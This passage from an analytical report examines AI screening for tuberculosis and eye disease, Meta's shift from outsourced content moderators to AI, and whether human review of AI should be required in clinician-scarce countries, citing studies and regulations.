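The KwaZulu-Natal researchers recommend testing everyone's sputum during a pilot, whatever their score. This avoids the problem but is expensive. Using WHO's calibration guidance, Scott and colleagues calculated that measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points requires at least 138 people with tuberculosis. Where 1% of people have it, a pilot would need to test about 13,800 people to find that many. Scott and colleagues put the cost of each test at about $17, so the tests alone would cost around $230,000. A new software version could then make the result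 out of date. A small programme is therefore likely to borrow a threshold from elsewhere or keep the manufacturer's.

### Eye screening in Zambia and Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms. To screen for this damage, a nurse photographs the back of each eye, and software determines whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Like the tuberculosis laboratory, the specialist examines only the patients who are referred, and so can correct wrong referrals but not missed cases. A healthy person who is referred loses a day to travel, but a patient whom the software wrongly clears may not return until their sight fails.

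Brown and Yamoah describe a 2019 validation study in Zambia, one of the first in sub-Saharan Africa, which found the software accurate enough to identify patients who needed referral. They add that the system then went into clinical use, but cite no source for this. Accuracy on a set of photographs does not show whether a busy clinic can produce photographs the software can read.

In a study published in 2020, Google researchers led by Emma Beede watched nurses use the company's eye-screening software in 11 clinics in Thailand. The software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were not dark enough. Those patients had to see a specialist, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong in the photograph. This is a safe way to handle a bad image, but it sends extra patients to the specialists whose workload the software was supposed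 to reduce. The software ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections also delayed screening.

A later study, led by the Thai ophthalmologist Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and published in 2022, had better results. It followed more than 7,600 patients at nine primary care sites. The software caught 91% of sight-threatening disease, while specialists who read the same images caught 85%. Both had a specificity of about 95%. Because the specialists read the images as a safety check, the study supports the software's accuracy but does not show what happens to patients when nobody reads them.

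### Do patients know, and can they ask for a human reading?

Brown and Yamoah claim that nobody tells Tanzanian patients about the software, and that patients there and in Zambia cannot formally ask for a human reading. They infer this mostly from what documents leave out. For Tanzania, they rely on a deployment guide and a study of early users, which describe software meant to work without trained readers. For Zambia, they rely on accuracy studies that mostly do not mention what anyone told patients. A nurse might explain the software without anyone recording it, and a patient might persuade a clinical officer to look at the X-ray.

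The claim that no formal right exists is the safer of the two, because a formal right would probably appear in a guideline or protocol. It is unclear what patients know. WHO's *Computer-aided detection* lists the software's acceptability to patients as a subject needing more research. The KwaZulu-Natal survey obtained written consent and had a radiologist read every X-ray, but as a research project it is a poor guide to routine screening. Interviews with patients outside a few screening sites would help show what they know.

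How much a human reading would help depends on the threshold. In Scott and colleagues' data, the software missed 190 of 501 cases at the manufacturer's threshold of 50. Expert readers found some abnormality in 429 of the 501, which must include at least 118 of the 190 the software missed. At a threshold of 5, the software missed only 48 cases, so a human reading could have caught at most 48 more.

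## What happens when platforms replace outsourced moderators with AI?

In tuberculosis screening, a laboratory can correct the software's false alarms. On a social media platform, the software's decision often takes effect immediately, and the user whose post was deleted is the person most likely to notice a false alarm. A harmful post that the software misses stays up until a user reports it or a moderator comes across it.

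### From detection to appeal

Content moderation usually has three stages. First, software scans posts. Some programs compare images with a library of banned ones, some look for listed words, and classifiers, which are models that learn from labelled examples, score how likely a post is to break a rule. Human moderators then review posts flagged by the software or other users and decide whether they stay up. Finally, a user who disagrees can appeal. If the platform lets the software remove posts by itself, no moderator reviews a removal before the user appeals, and a person may not handle the appeal either.

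The moderators in the middle stage provide the human check, and many of them work for contractors. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, describes how platforms came to outsource moderation. It covers Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Facebook first used college students as moderators. As platforms grew, they turned to outsourcing firms in countries with lower wages and weaker labour protection. Facebook alone now uses more than 15,000 outsourced moderators. Four firms dominate the work in the languages studied: Teleperformance, Majorel (which Teleperformance later bought), Sama and Concentrix. They run offices in Kenya, Morocco, Tunisia and Peru.

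### Half a minute per post

Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day or lose income. An eight-hour shift with an hour's break leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each item. Many had answered advertisements for customer service or data annotation, and learned only in training what the job was. The training lasted about two weeks, used examples from sources like American celebrity pages and left out the graphic material. On the job, they watched disturbing content for hours with little psychological support. Some employers deducted any time taken to recover from the daily hour's break. Harrison Dupré notes that critics have called Sama, Meta's long-time moderation partner in Africa, a "sweatshop".

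These moderators often lacked the local knowledge to judge what they saw. Firms in Kenya hire mostly Kenyans to avoid arranging visas, so Kenyans decide on most Tanzanian posts too. A Tunisian moderator may get posts from the Gulf in an unfamiliar dialect. Some moderators in the Tamil study received text that software had translated into English, and nobody told them the original language. A person who has half a minute to judge a machine translation is close to being a nominal reviewer, so AI would not have to perform very well to match the old system.

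Poor moderation in local languages has had terrible consequences before. Elswah and colleagues name Myanmar and Tigray, in Ethiopia, among the places where platforms' failure to moderate contributed to violence. After internal documents leaked in 2021, Facebook said native speakers were reviewing posts in more than 70 languages, according to TechCentral. But leaked documents also indicate that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content that year, according to Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*.

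### What Meta changed in 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would gradually rely less on contractors over "the next few years". Each new AI system would take over only after it had consistently outperformed the existing methods. Meta wanted the systems to do repetitive reviews of graphic content and to police drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing tactics. It said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

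The change seems to have happened quickly. According to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), AI had taken over about half of human review requests by June, and Meta planned to raise AI's share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises the same report but dates the 50% figure to 2025, which would mean that much of the change came before the announcement. Meta denies that its motive is to save money.

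Contractors were the first to lose work, but Meta also cut its own staff. It laid off about 10% of its workforce in May and dropped plans for a second round in November, according to Arise News' *Meta's AI workforce revolution falters as Zuckerberg scraps second layoff wave*. The 8,000 people who lost their jobs included members of the integrity teams, which deal with hate speech, incitement and organised disinformation, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. APC, a network of digital rights groups, fears that the cuts will do the most damage in countries where online abuse has quickly led to offline violence.

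The Guardian's November report described what was left after layoffs, according to employees. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says that the layoffs cut some groups "by half or two-thirds". Harrison Dupré's summary implies smaller cuts of a third to a half. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

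TikTok also announced plans in July to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, after several rounds of cuts to its moderators in Singapore, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

### Fewer mistakes on average

Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting against posts, and find 10% more actual violations. Its employees say the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts that break no rules. Some also told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast and lacked good measures of the AI's performance. Meta rejects this. It has not published details of the tests behind its figures, and the employees, who are anonymous, gave no error rates.

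Both accounts could be true. Suppose a platform makes 100,000 moderation decisions, 90,000 in widely used languages and 10,000 in one low-resource language, and human moderators get 10% wrong in each group.

| | Decisions | Human mistakes | AI mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 90,000 | 9,000 (10%) | 6,700 (7.4%) | 26% fewer |
| Low-resource language | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 2,000 (20%) | Twice as many |
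| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 8,700 (8.7%) | 13% fewer |

The platform can truthfully announce 13% fewer mistakes while the error rate doubles for people who write in the smaller language. The smaller the language, the less mistakes in it affect the total. If the language accounted for 1% of decisions, mistakes in it could increase fivefold and the total would still fall by 13%, as long as mistakes in the other languages fell by about 17%.

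No published evidence shows that this has happened at Meta. Figures by language would settle the question, but Meta's public reports give worldwide averages instead. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also put wrong removals at less than 0.1% of all posts. With hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, that rate allows for up to 100 million wrong removals per 100 billion posts.

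A single software fault can cause far more wrong removals than one careless moderator in Nairobi could. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug more than doubled wrong removals for a very brief period in late 2025. Meta noticed that bug, but one that affected only Quechua might have left the worldwide figure almost unchanged.

The 13% also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, and monitors accuracy afterwards. This test is sensible where such reviewers exist, but Meta may have few of them for languages like Quechua. Elswah and colleagues learned that one major social media company had brought in Quechua-language moderators only a few years earlier.

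Meta's models learn partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online. Where those reviewers were guessing at the meaning of a dialect, the models may learn their guesses. As Meta cuts reviewers, it also gets fewer new human decisions to correct the models with.

Complaints about wrongful bans have grown, but they are poor evidence about the new systems. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The count depends on people knowing about the group, so some of the increase may reflect publicity. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the New York Times documented five cases of lost accounts in July, and that Meta said its older tools had made all five bans.

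### How much accuracy depends on language

The best independent measurement comes from Twitter, because the company gave researchers broad access to its data before its sale in late 2022. Tonneau and colleagues collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022. Trained native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000 in eight languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. About 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and violent threats were no more likely to have disappeared than other hate.

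The researchers then tested whether several classifiers and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, could have done the job alone. In every language, the software either missed much of the hate or flagged a lot of harmless posts. GPT-5.1 caught most hateful tweets but wrongly flagged very many others. Results were especially poor in the non-European languages. The software did worse in English than in several other European languages, even though developers have more English data, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the results. Many of the errors involved posts that were rude without attacking a protected group, or that quoted hate to object to it.

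The software was much better at ranking tweets. On average, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top-scoring 3.2%. In a million tweets, the top 32,000 would include roughly 1,450 hateful ones. A platform that deleted all 32,000 automatically would remove about 21 non-hateful tweets for every hateful one. Moderators who spent 25 seconds on each tweet could check all 32,000 in about 220 hours, compared with 6,900 hours for the full million.

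Twitter had too few moderators, even with software ranking the posts. In a simulation, the number it reported would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate, on average across six languages. About 1,000 moderators could have greatly reduced exposure in German, but Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many, partly because the software was worse at ranking Arabic posts. Arabic remained "effectively unmoderated", as did Spanish and Portuguese, which are not low-resource languages.

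These results don't measure Meta's current systems. Meta's models have learned from its moderators' decisions, whereas the researchers gave GPT-5.1 no examples. Newer models should do better than GPT-5.1. Human annotators also agreed only moderately on what counted as hate, which limits how accurate any system can look. None of the eight languages is from sub-Saharan Africa.

The evidence on African languages is less complete but points the same way. *AfriHate* (2025) is a collection of hateful and abusive posts in 15 African languages, labelled by native speakers. Models' performance on it depended heavily on the language, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes tests of several models in 14 African languages on seven general language tasks, none of which was moderation.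 Every model scored higher in English than its average across the African languages, with Zulu and Hausa in the middle and Wolof among the weakest. Large models can still perform well in a smaller language, as four of the five in the Rwandan health study did in Kinyarwanda. Meta's claim to cover the languages of 98% of people online may be true, but it doesn't show how accurate its systems are in each language they accept.

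### Too many removals in Tamil, too few in Quechua

For the CDT study, Elswah and colleagues surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries between April 2024 and March 2025, asking whether a platform had ever removed or restricted their posts.

| Language group | Reported a removal or restriction |
|---|---|
| Tamil | 58% |
| Quechua | 42% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41% |
| Kiswahili | 22% |

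Some of the posts will have broken the rules, so these percentages are not error rates. Kiswahili users who had lost posts often gave rule-breaking as the reason. People who felt wronged may also have been more likely to answer the survey. The survey came before Meta's 2026 announcement, so it covers moderation by a mix of outsourced workers and older software.

A low removal rate can also mean that nobody is reviewing the posts. Several Quechua speakers said they switched from Spanish to Quechua to say things a platform might remove, because Quechua posts often went unmoderated. This lack of moderation also protects people who harass Quechua speakers. Former moderators recalled leaving harmful Quechua posts up because the insults had no Spanish equivalent in the rules. One company's representative said the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish before review. This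 surprised the language researchers the CDT team consulted, who did not think the technology was ready.

To find out why the software struggles, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts for *Think Outside the Data*. The experts worked mostly on the same four languages, and a few were from the safety teams of Meta, TikTok and OpenAI. One cause was that many older programs cut words down to a root before analysing them, which works tolerably in English. In Tamil, where one root can produce thousands of words, this turned a term for nipples that is common in sexual harassment into the word for "sprout", and the software let it through.

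A large language model doesn't need to cut words to their roots, so that mistake may disappear. Other problems will probably last longer. People mix languages in one sentence, or write Arabic and Tamil in Latin letters, and data collection tools often mistake the result for English. Slang also changes. During the Kenyan election of 2007–08, people used *madoadoa* ("spots") to stir up ethnic hatred. By 2022 they had turned to *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), a phrase from a popular song. Meta says its new systems adapt quickly to regional code words. That may be true, but someone first has to recognise that a song lyric has become a threat, and a Kenyan moderator who follows the news is well placed to do so.

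Several experts blamed money more than technology. One who had worked at Meta said the safety team put the United States first because most revenue came from Western markets. Some of the others run start-ups that want the big platforms to pay for their data, so they have an interest in saying the platforms underinvest. The experts' complaint about researchers' access to platform data is easier to verify. Meta has shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow public posts, and TikTok offers its research access only in the United States and Europe. A researcher in Dar es Salaam therefore can't repeat for Kiswahili what Tonneau and colleagues did for Arabic, and outsiders can't see most of the errors a platform makes there.

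JamiiForums, a Tanzanian site with three million users, still relies mainly on human moderators and assigns them posts from their own country. Elswah and colleagues found its users more satisfied, but doubted that the method could work for a platform with billions of posts.

### Who can ask for a person to look again?

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a legal right to challenge moderation decisions. A platform must let them complain free of charge for at least six months after it removes a post or suspends an account. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not automate those decisions entirely. A user who loses can go to a certified dispute settlement body outside the company, although its decision is not binding. The smallest companies are exempt from these duties.

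The Act also requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. This requirement covers Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Kiswahili or Tamil, which have about 80 million each.

It is less clear how much human attention a European complaint gets. The Act requires supervision, but a company might argue that one employee overseeing thousands of automated decisions is enough. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud but never told Hanson which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta replied, "You cannot request another review of this decision." The outside dispute body should still have been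 available, but someone who believed that message would have had no reason to look for it.

Elsewhere, users depend on what each company chooses to offer. Meta says that in every country, human reviewers make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but for a single deleted post it says only that users can appeal. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation, wrote that people with disabled accounts often can't appeal or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable" (quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026)). Constantin reports that more than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta for human review of appeals.

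Many users in the CDT study bypassed the official process by asking for help from a local digital rights group with contacts inside the company. This worked best in the Maghreb, which has a strong network of such groups, but many countries have nothing similar. This route also depends on the contacts keeping their jobs. A Meta employee told the Guardian that even people who know someone at the company now struggle to reach anyone who can help.

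Appeals matter beyond the individual case because each reversal shows the platform a mistake. Suppose software wrongly removes 1,000 Kiswahili posts, and 100 of the users who posted them appeal. A Kiswahili-speaking reviewer might restore 80 of the posts, while a second model prone to the same errors as the first might restore 20. With the model handling appeals, the platform would record 20 mistakes instead of 80, and a manager could conclude that moderation in Kiswahili had improved.

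### Sparing people the worst material

The strongest argument for Meta's change is that fewer people will have to watch killings and child abuse for a living. The moderators whom AI replaces were often traumatised, and error rates don't measure the harm done to Kenyan or Tunisian workers to protect users. Even an AI somewhat less accurate than those moderators might be worth using for this reason alone.

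Automation doesn't remove all of that harm. As software takes over decisions, contract workers increasingly label examples to train it, according to Elswah and colleagues. Some of those examples will be as disturbing as the posts they used to review. Moderators who are replaced also lose their income, in places where outsourcing firms recruit unemployed young people because other work is scarce.

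Automation spares moderators the most distress on graphic posts, while language causes most errors on text posts. A model can often recognise a beheading video whatever language the caption is in, and a matching tool can block further copies without anyone watching them again. Ethnic insults in Sheng, the Kenyan street slang, need a moderator who knows Sheng, but that person can usually review them without seeing any gore. A platform could therefore automate most of the graphic material and keep its Kiswahili and Tamil speakers for text. Some graphic posts would still need a person, because footage of a massacre may be propaganda or a witness's evidence of a crime, and platforms have wrongly removed records of human rights abuses before.

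For the moderators who remain, Elswah and colleagues recommend better pay, proper psychological support and targets based on accuracy instead of volume. A quota of 500 posts a day instead of 1,000 would give each moderator about 50 seconds per post and halve the number of disturbing posts they see, but the same work would require twice as many moderators.

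## Should a human reviewer be required where there are none to spare?

Meta could afford to pay more moderators, but a mobile X-ray team in rural Tanzania may not find a radiologist to hire. Requiring a person to check every result could stop the team from using the software at all. For this reason, some writers on health and law argue that strict oversight rules do harm in places with few clinicians.

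### The case for going without

The argument runs as follows:

- Where clinicians are scarce, patients who don't get AI get poor care or none.
- The AI is at least as good as what they would otherwise get.
- Requiring human review would keep the AI out, because nobody is free to do the reviewing.
- The requirement therefore leaves patients worse off.

Vota (2025) argues in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* that the choice in many low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) is "between AI-assisted care and no care at all". As evidence that AI is good enough, he cites a Microsoft system that diagnosed cases four times as accurately as doctors. However, those cases were difficult ones from a medical journal, and the doctors had to work without reference books or colleagues. Vota concludes that withholding AI is becoming indefensible, but he still wants people to oversee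 it.

A legal version of the argument starts from the right to health, which covers both access to care and its quality. Oversight rules are usually written for AI that assists an expert. A remote clinic buys the software because it has no expert, so it can't meet a rule that requires one. On this view, the state should instead oversee the software by certifying each system before use, regulating it afterwards and giving patients a legal remedy for harm.

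*Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* (2026) argues that patients are entitled to AI tools only where the tools significantly improve outcomes, because "poor quality care may be worse than no care at all".

### What patients would do without the AI

Vota's description fits a van that screens remote villages without a radiologist well, but it fits Penda's clinics poorly, because a clinical officer sees the patient there anyway. Some shortages also reflect a lack of money for salaries, since many trained health workers in Africa are unemployed. At Meta, the alternative to AI was the company's existing moderators. *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* (2020) argues that software reaching patients whom no health worker could see raises different ethical concerns from software displacing a workforce that functions well.

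Someone who texts a health service might otherwise travel to a clinic. Suppose 1,000 women text about a real emergency. The software recognises 80% of the emergencies, and 85% of the women it tells to go to hospital do so. The women it wrongly reassures are half as likely to go as they would have been without the service.

If only 400 of the 1,000 women would have gone to hospital on their own, 720 go when the service is available. But if 800 would have gone on their own, only 760 go when it is available. The same chatbot can therefore help in a district where few women reach hospital and do harm in one where most do. Even in the first district, 40 women who would otherwise have gone stay at home.

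These numbers are invented, except for the 85%, which matches Jacaranda's figure for the women it flags. Jacaranda's staff phone those women, so a service without staff would probably do worse.

### What the answer-rating studies measured

Two African studies provide the most direct support for the claim that AI is at least as good as the available clinicians. Rutunda and colleagues collected 5,609 usable questions from community health workers in four Rwandan districts. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, used short case descriptions that Kenyan nurses wrote. In both studies, clinicians and five models answered the questions, and experienced doctors scored a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions and potential harm.

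| | Rwanda | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions | 101 community health workers | 145 nurses |
| Sample rated | 524 questions, 506 kept | 507 vignettes |
| Who answered them | 14 general practitioners and 6 senior nurses | 51 doctors, most with under a year's experience |
| Models | Gemini-2, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Meditron-70B | Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4.1, o3, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma |

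In Rwanda, all five models outscored the clinicians. The best, Gemini-2, averaged 4.49 and beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points. In Kenya, the models scored higher on nine of the 11 criteria. The doctors averaged 3.68 for how unlikely their answers were to cause harm, and the models averaged 4.54 to 4.81. One of the largest gaps was in not leaving out critical information, where the doctors scored 2.58 and the models 4.16 to 4.68.

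These large gaps make it plausible that a model's written answer is often better than a junior doctor's, but they don't show that a health worker can safely act on that answer without anyone checking it.

For one thing, the models got unusually good questions. The Rwandan health workers were trained to describe a case, including the patient's age and history. Nurses then rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions they submitted, about one in five, for faults such as missing information or inaudible recordings. A live service would receive the faulty questions too, and would need to ask for missing details. Neither study tested follow-up questions, since each model gave a single reply.

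The Kenyan doctors and models also had different tasks. The doctors were advising a nurse and wrote a median of 100 words by hand. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, and the models' median answer lengths ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. A longer answer can include more precautions, but it also takes longer to read. At 200 words a minute, 1,015 words would take about five minutes, nearly half of a typical consultation at Penda.

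The raters weren't told who had written each answer, but Mwaniki and colleagues concede that length and style may have revealed it. They say the scores don't justify replacing clinicians, and that some of the doctors' low scores may reflect sensible advice for a clinic with few resources. The researchers also removed 231 poor or incomplete human answers before the comparison, which worked in the doctors' favour.

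Pairs of raters often disagreed about the same answer. Their agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure tends to be low when most scores bunch near the top, so it probably makes the ratings of the models look less reliable than they were.

Averages are also a poor measure of rare, dangerous mistakes. Even if none of a model's 506 Rwandan answers had been dangerous, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. Applied to the 14.4 million questions a year estimated earlier for Rwanda, that rate would produce about 85,000 dangerous answers.

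A model's rating can be far from its performance in a clinic. GPT-4o averaged 4.48 in Rwanda, yet doctors found harmful advice in 7.8% of its responses at Penda in 2024. The studies used different prompts and panels, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the notes at Penda came from real visits.

In a Nigerian study, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), health workers remained in charge of the answers. In March 2024, 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Lagos answered 15 questions, first unaided and then with ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model. Clinicians rated the assisted answers higher on every measure, although some of the gain may have come from answering the same question a second time.

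Community health workers gained the most from ChatGPT's help and questioned it least. When asked whether they sometimes disagreed with it, they typically answered "strongly disagree", while doctors and nurses were closer to neutral. If the law required a human reviewer and only a community health worker was available, the review might often be a formality.

The AI may still be better than the alternative. At Penda, doctors had safety concerns about 37% of the clinical officers' own first notes, so the human standard isn't high. But we have to compare them separately on each task, because a model that writes better answers than a junior doctor may still fail to spot an emergency, as several did in the tests of maternal health messages.

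### How much review would keep the AI out?

The argument is strongest against a rule that a person must approve every output. In the Rwandan example, such a rule would require nearly 350 full-time clinicians.

Lighter oversight duties require far fewer staff. PROMPTS needs only 18 nurses because the AI answers most messages itself. A law requiring a nurse to approve each reply might have kept PROMPTS out, but a law requiring only that someone be able to step in would not have. So even where the AI is better than the alternative, the argument works only against requiring the most demanding kind of review.

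### Unequal protection, blame and missing staff

One objection is that going without review sets a lower standard for poor patients. Brodeur and colleagues describe close human oversight of some chatbots in richer countries. A doctor must rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot run by the French health insurer Alan, within 15 minutes. Staff monitored every response from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contacted patients if a reply was inappropriate. The symptom chatbots in Ghana have no such oversight.

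Mainz, Munch and Bjerring argue in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* that medical AI need not always meet the standards set for people. Their argument supports treating software differently from doctors, but it doesn't justify giving patients in Accra less protection from the same software than patients in Paris.

A defender of AI without human review could answer that a review requirement copied from Paris may leave patients in Accra with no service. That argument is convincing when a public programme has no money for reviewers and has shown that its software helps local patients, but much less so when it comes from a company that could pay for review and prefers not to.

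Another objection is that software can't answer for its mistakes. Chris Zielinski, a reader who replied to Vota, pointed out that a patient can seek redress from a person who makes a diagnostic error. But Zielinski also asked "what is the staffing benefit?" if a doctor is required every time.

In *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI*, McCoy, Bihorac and colleagues (2025) worry that AI will divert money and attention from the staff and supplies that clinics lack. They note that more than half of the health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and that even a perfect prediction of sepsis is useless without antibiotics. They conclude that AI can't work well or ethically until a health system has enough staff, supplies and infrastructure to provide effective care.

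Running a model would take little money away from hiring staff. The US$63,000 a year for Rwanda's 14.4 million answers would pay about six clinical officers at Kenyan rates, too few to answer 60,000 health workers. Phones, software maintenance and training would cost more than running the model. The political effect could be larger still if ministers feel less pressure to fund nursing posts once a chatbot is available. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens in health services, although Meta's cuts show that an organisation may use AI to replace reviewers rather than fill a gap.

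Waiting for a complete health system also does harm, because people fall ill in the meantime. A government could instead approve the use of AI without human review for a few years at a time and renew the approval only if it had met its own targets for hiring staff.

Vota has since become more cautious. In a later article for ICTworks, the website he co-founded, he still argues that refusing to use AI has ethical downsides, but complains that "the urgency argument has been weaponized" to expand the use of unproven tools.

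### A human override everywhere

Brown and Yamoah propose that every autonomous diagnostic system, however accurate, should have a human override. A patient or clinician could then ask a health professional to review a result before anyone acts on it. Hospitals and ministries could adopt the rule without waiting for new laws by checking for an override before they buy a system. Brown and Yamoah present the proposal as a hypothesis and leave open whether poorly resourced facilities could carry it out.

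The workload depends on how many people ask for a review. If patients or health workers requested one for 2% of the answers in the Rwandan example, seven full-time clinicians could handle the requests. But patients can only ask if they know that software made the decision, so Brown and Yamoah also want clinics to tell them in plain language, perhaps through a health worker or a notice on the phone screen.

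An override doesn't always need a specialist. At a tuberculosis site with no radiologist, staff could offer the sputum test to anyone who doubts a negative X-ray result. In the South African screening model described earlier, software with a threshold of 50 clears 8,918 of 10,000 people, 38 of whom are ill. If 1% of those cleared asked for the test, the programme would do 89 more tests at about $17 each, or around $1,500 in total.

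That is manageable, but 89 people chosen at random would include, on average, fewer than one of the 38. The override would find more of them only if ill people were much more likely to request it than healthy ones. Many people with tuberculosis feel well. The override lets patients challenge a result they doubt, but it can't be a programme's main protection against missed cases.

Review can also delay urgent care. If a chatbot tells a bleeding woman to go to hospital, she should leave at once and not wait for a nurse to confirm the advice. A workable rule would let patients act immediately on advice to seek care and concentrate review on advice to stay at home.

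### When a required reviewer gives false assurance

Even where there are enough reviewers, they may provide little protection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws and proposals, and found that they assume without testing that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Most of the research suggests that people can't do so reliably. Requiring human oversight can therefore make a flawed system seem safe enough to use.

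Requiring human review can also shift blame to staff who have little control over the system. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, a health ministry could buy unreliable triage software, have nurses countersign its results and then blame a nurse for a missed emergency.

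Green's evidence comes mainly from courts, police and experiments in rich countries, and predates today's chatbots. Penda's clinical officers stopped 42% of the harmful outputs they saw, which is far from reliable but better than no review.

Green also doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone. A public agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans would work. It could use the system only after public review and approval. If officials trusted an algorithm only because staff would often override it, they would have to improve it or stop using it. By that standard, a bad system would be unacceptable whether or not reviewers were available.

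Green's proposal and state certification both depend on capable institutions. According to *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* (2024), relying on American or European approvals assumes that the same standards and data suit poorer countries. *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* (2026) found that fewer than 10% of the health institutions it reviewed in these countries offered structured AI training. Certifying tuberculosis software also would not stop a programme from choosing a threshold that misses many cases.

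### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act does not require a person to review every output. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, reverse any output and stop the system. The measures should suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, is the only use for which the article generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that organisations using high-risk systems must also give overseers enough training, authority and support.

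These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission may also limit the Act where a sector's other laws contain equivalent rules.

The Act covers AI that companies place on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley notes, so it gives a patient in Tanzania little direct protection. If a company sells the same product in both places, the Tanzanian clinic may get the override button that European law required without having anyone trained to use it.

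World Health Organization (WHO) guidance doesn't bind governments. In 2021, WHO set out the principle that people should remain in control of medical decisions, yet in the same year it recommended tuberculosis software in place of human readers. These positions are compatible if control means choosing the software, setting its threshold and monitoring its results, but not if it means reading every X-ray. In *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), which covers models that can process text, images and other data, WHO asks governments to have a regulator assess and approve such models for health care, and to require independent audits after large-scale release. When WHO issued this guidance, it warned that the technology could be "dangerous" for people in poorer countries (Adam, 2024, *Medical AI could be 'dangerous' for poorer nations, WHO warns*).

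Data protection laws in Kenya, Rwanda, Nigeria and South Africa restrict some fully automated decisions. India's data protection law has no equivalent restriction, but the country's telemedicine guidelines mention AI directly.

| Country | Rule | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Data Protection Act, 2019: people can refuse significant decisions based solely on automated processing. They must receive written notice of such a decision and can request a new one. | Exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that another law authorises |
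| Rwanda | Data protection law, 2021: a similar right to refuse | Similar exceptions |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Act, 2023: a similar right, with human intervention on request in some cases | Similar exceptions |
| South Africa | Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013: restricts significant decisions based solely on automated profiling, including profiles of a person's health | Exceptions for contracts, laws and codes of conduct |
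| India | Telemedicine Practice Guidelines, 2020: AI may assist a doctor but may not counsel patients or prescribe | Address platforms that connect patients with doctors |

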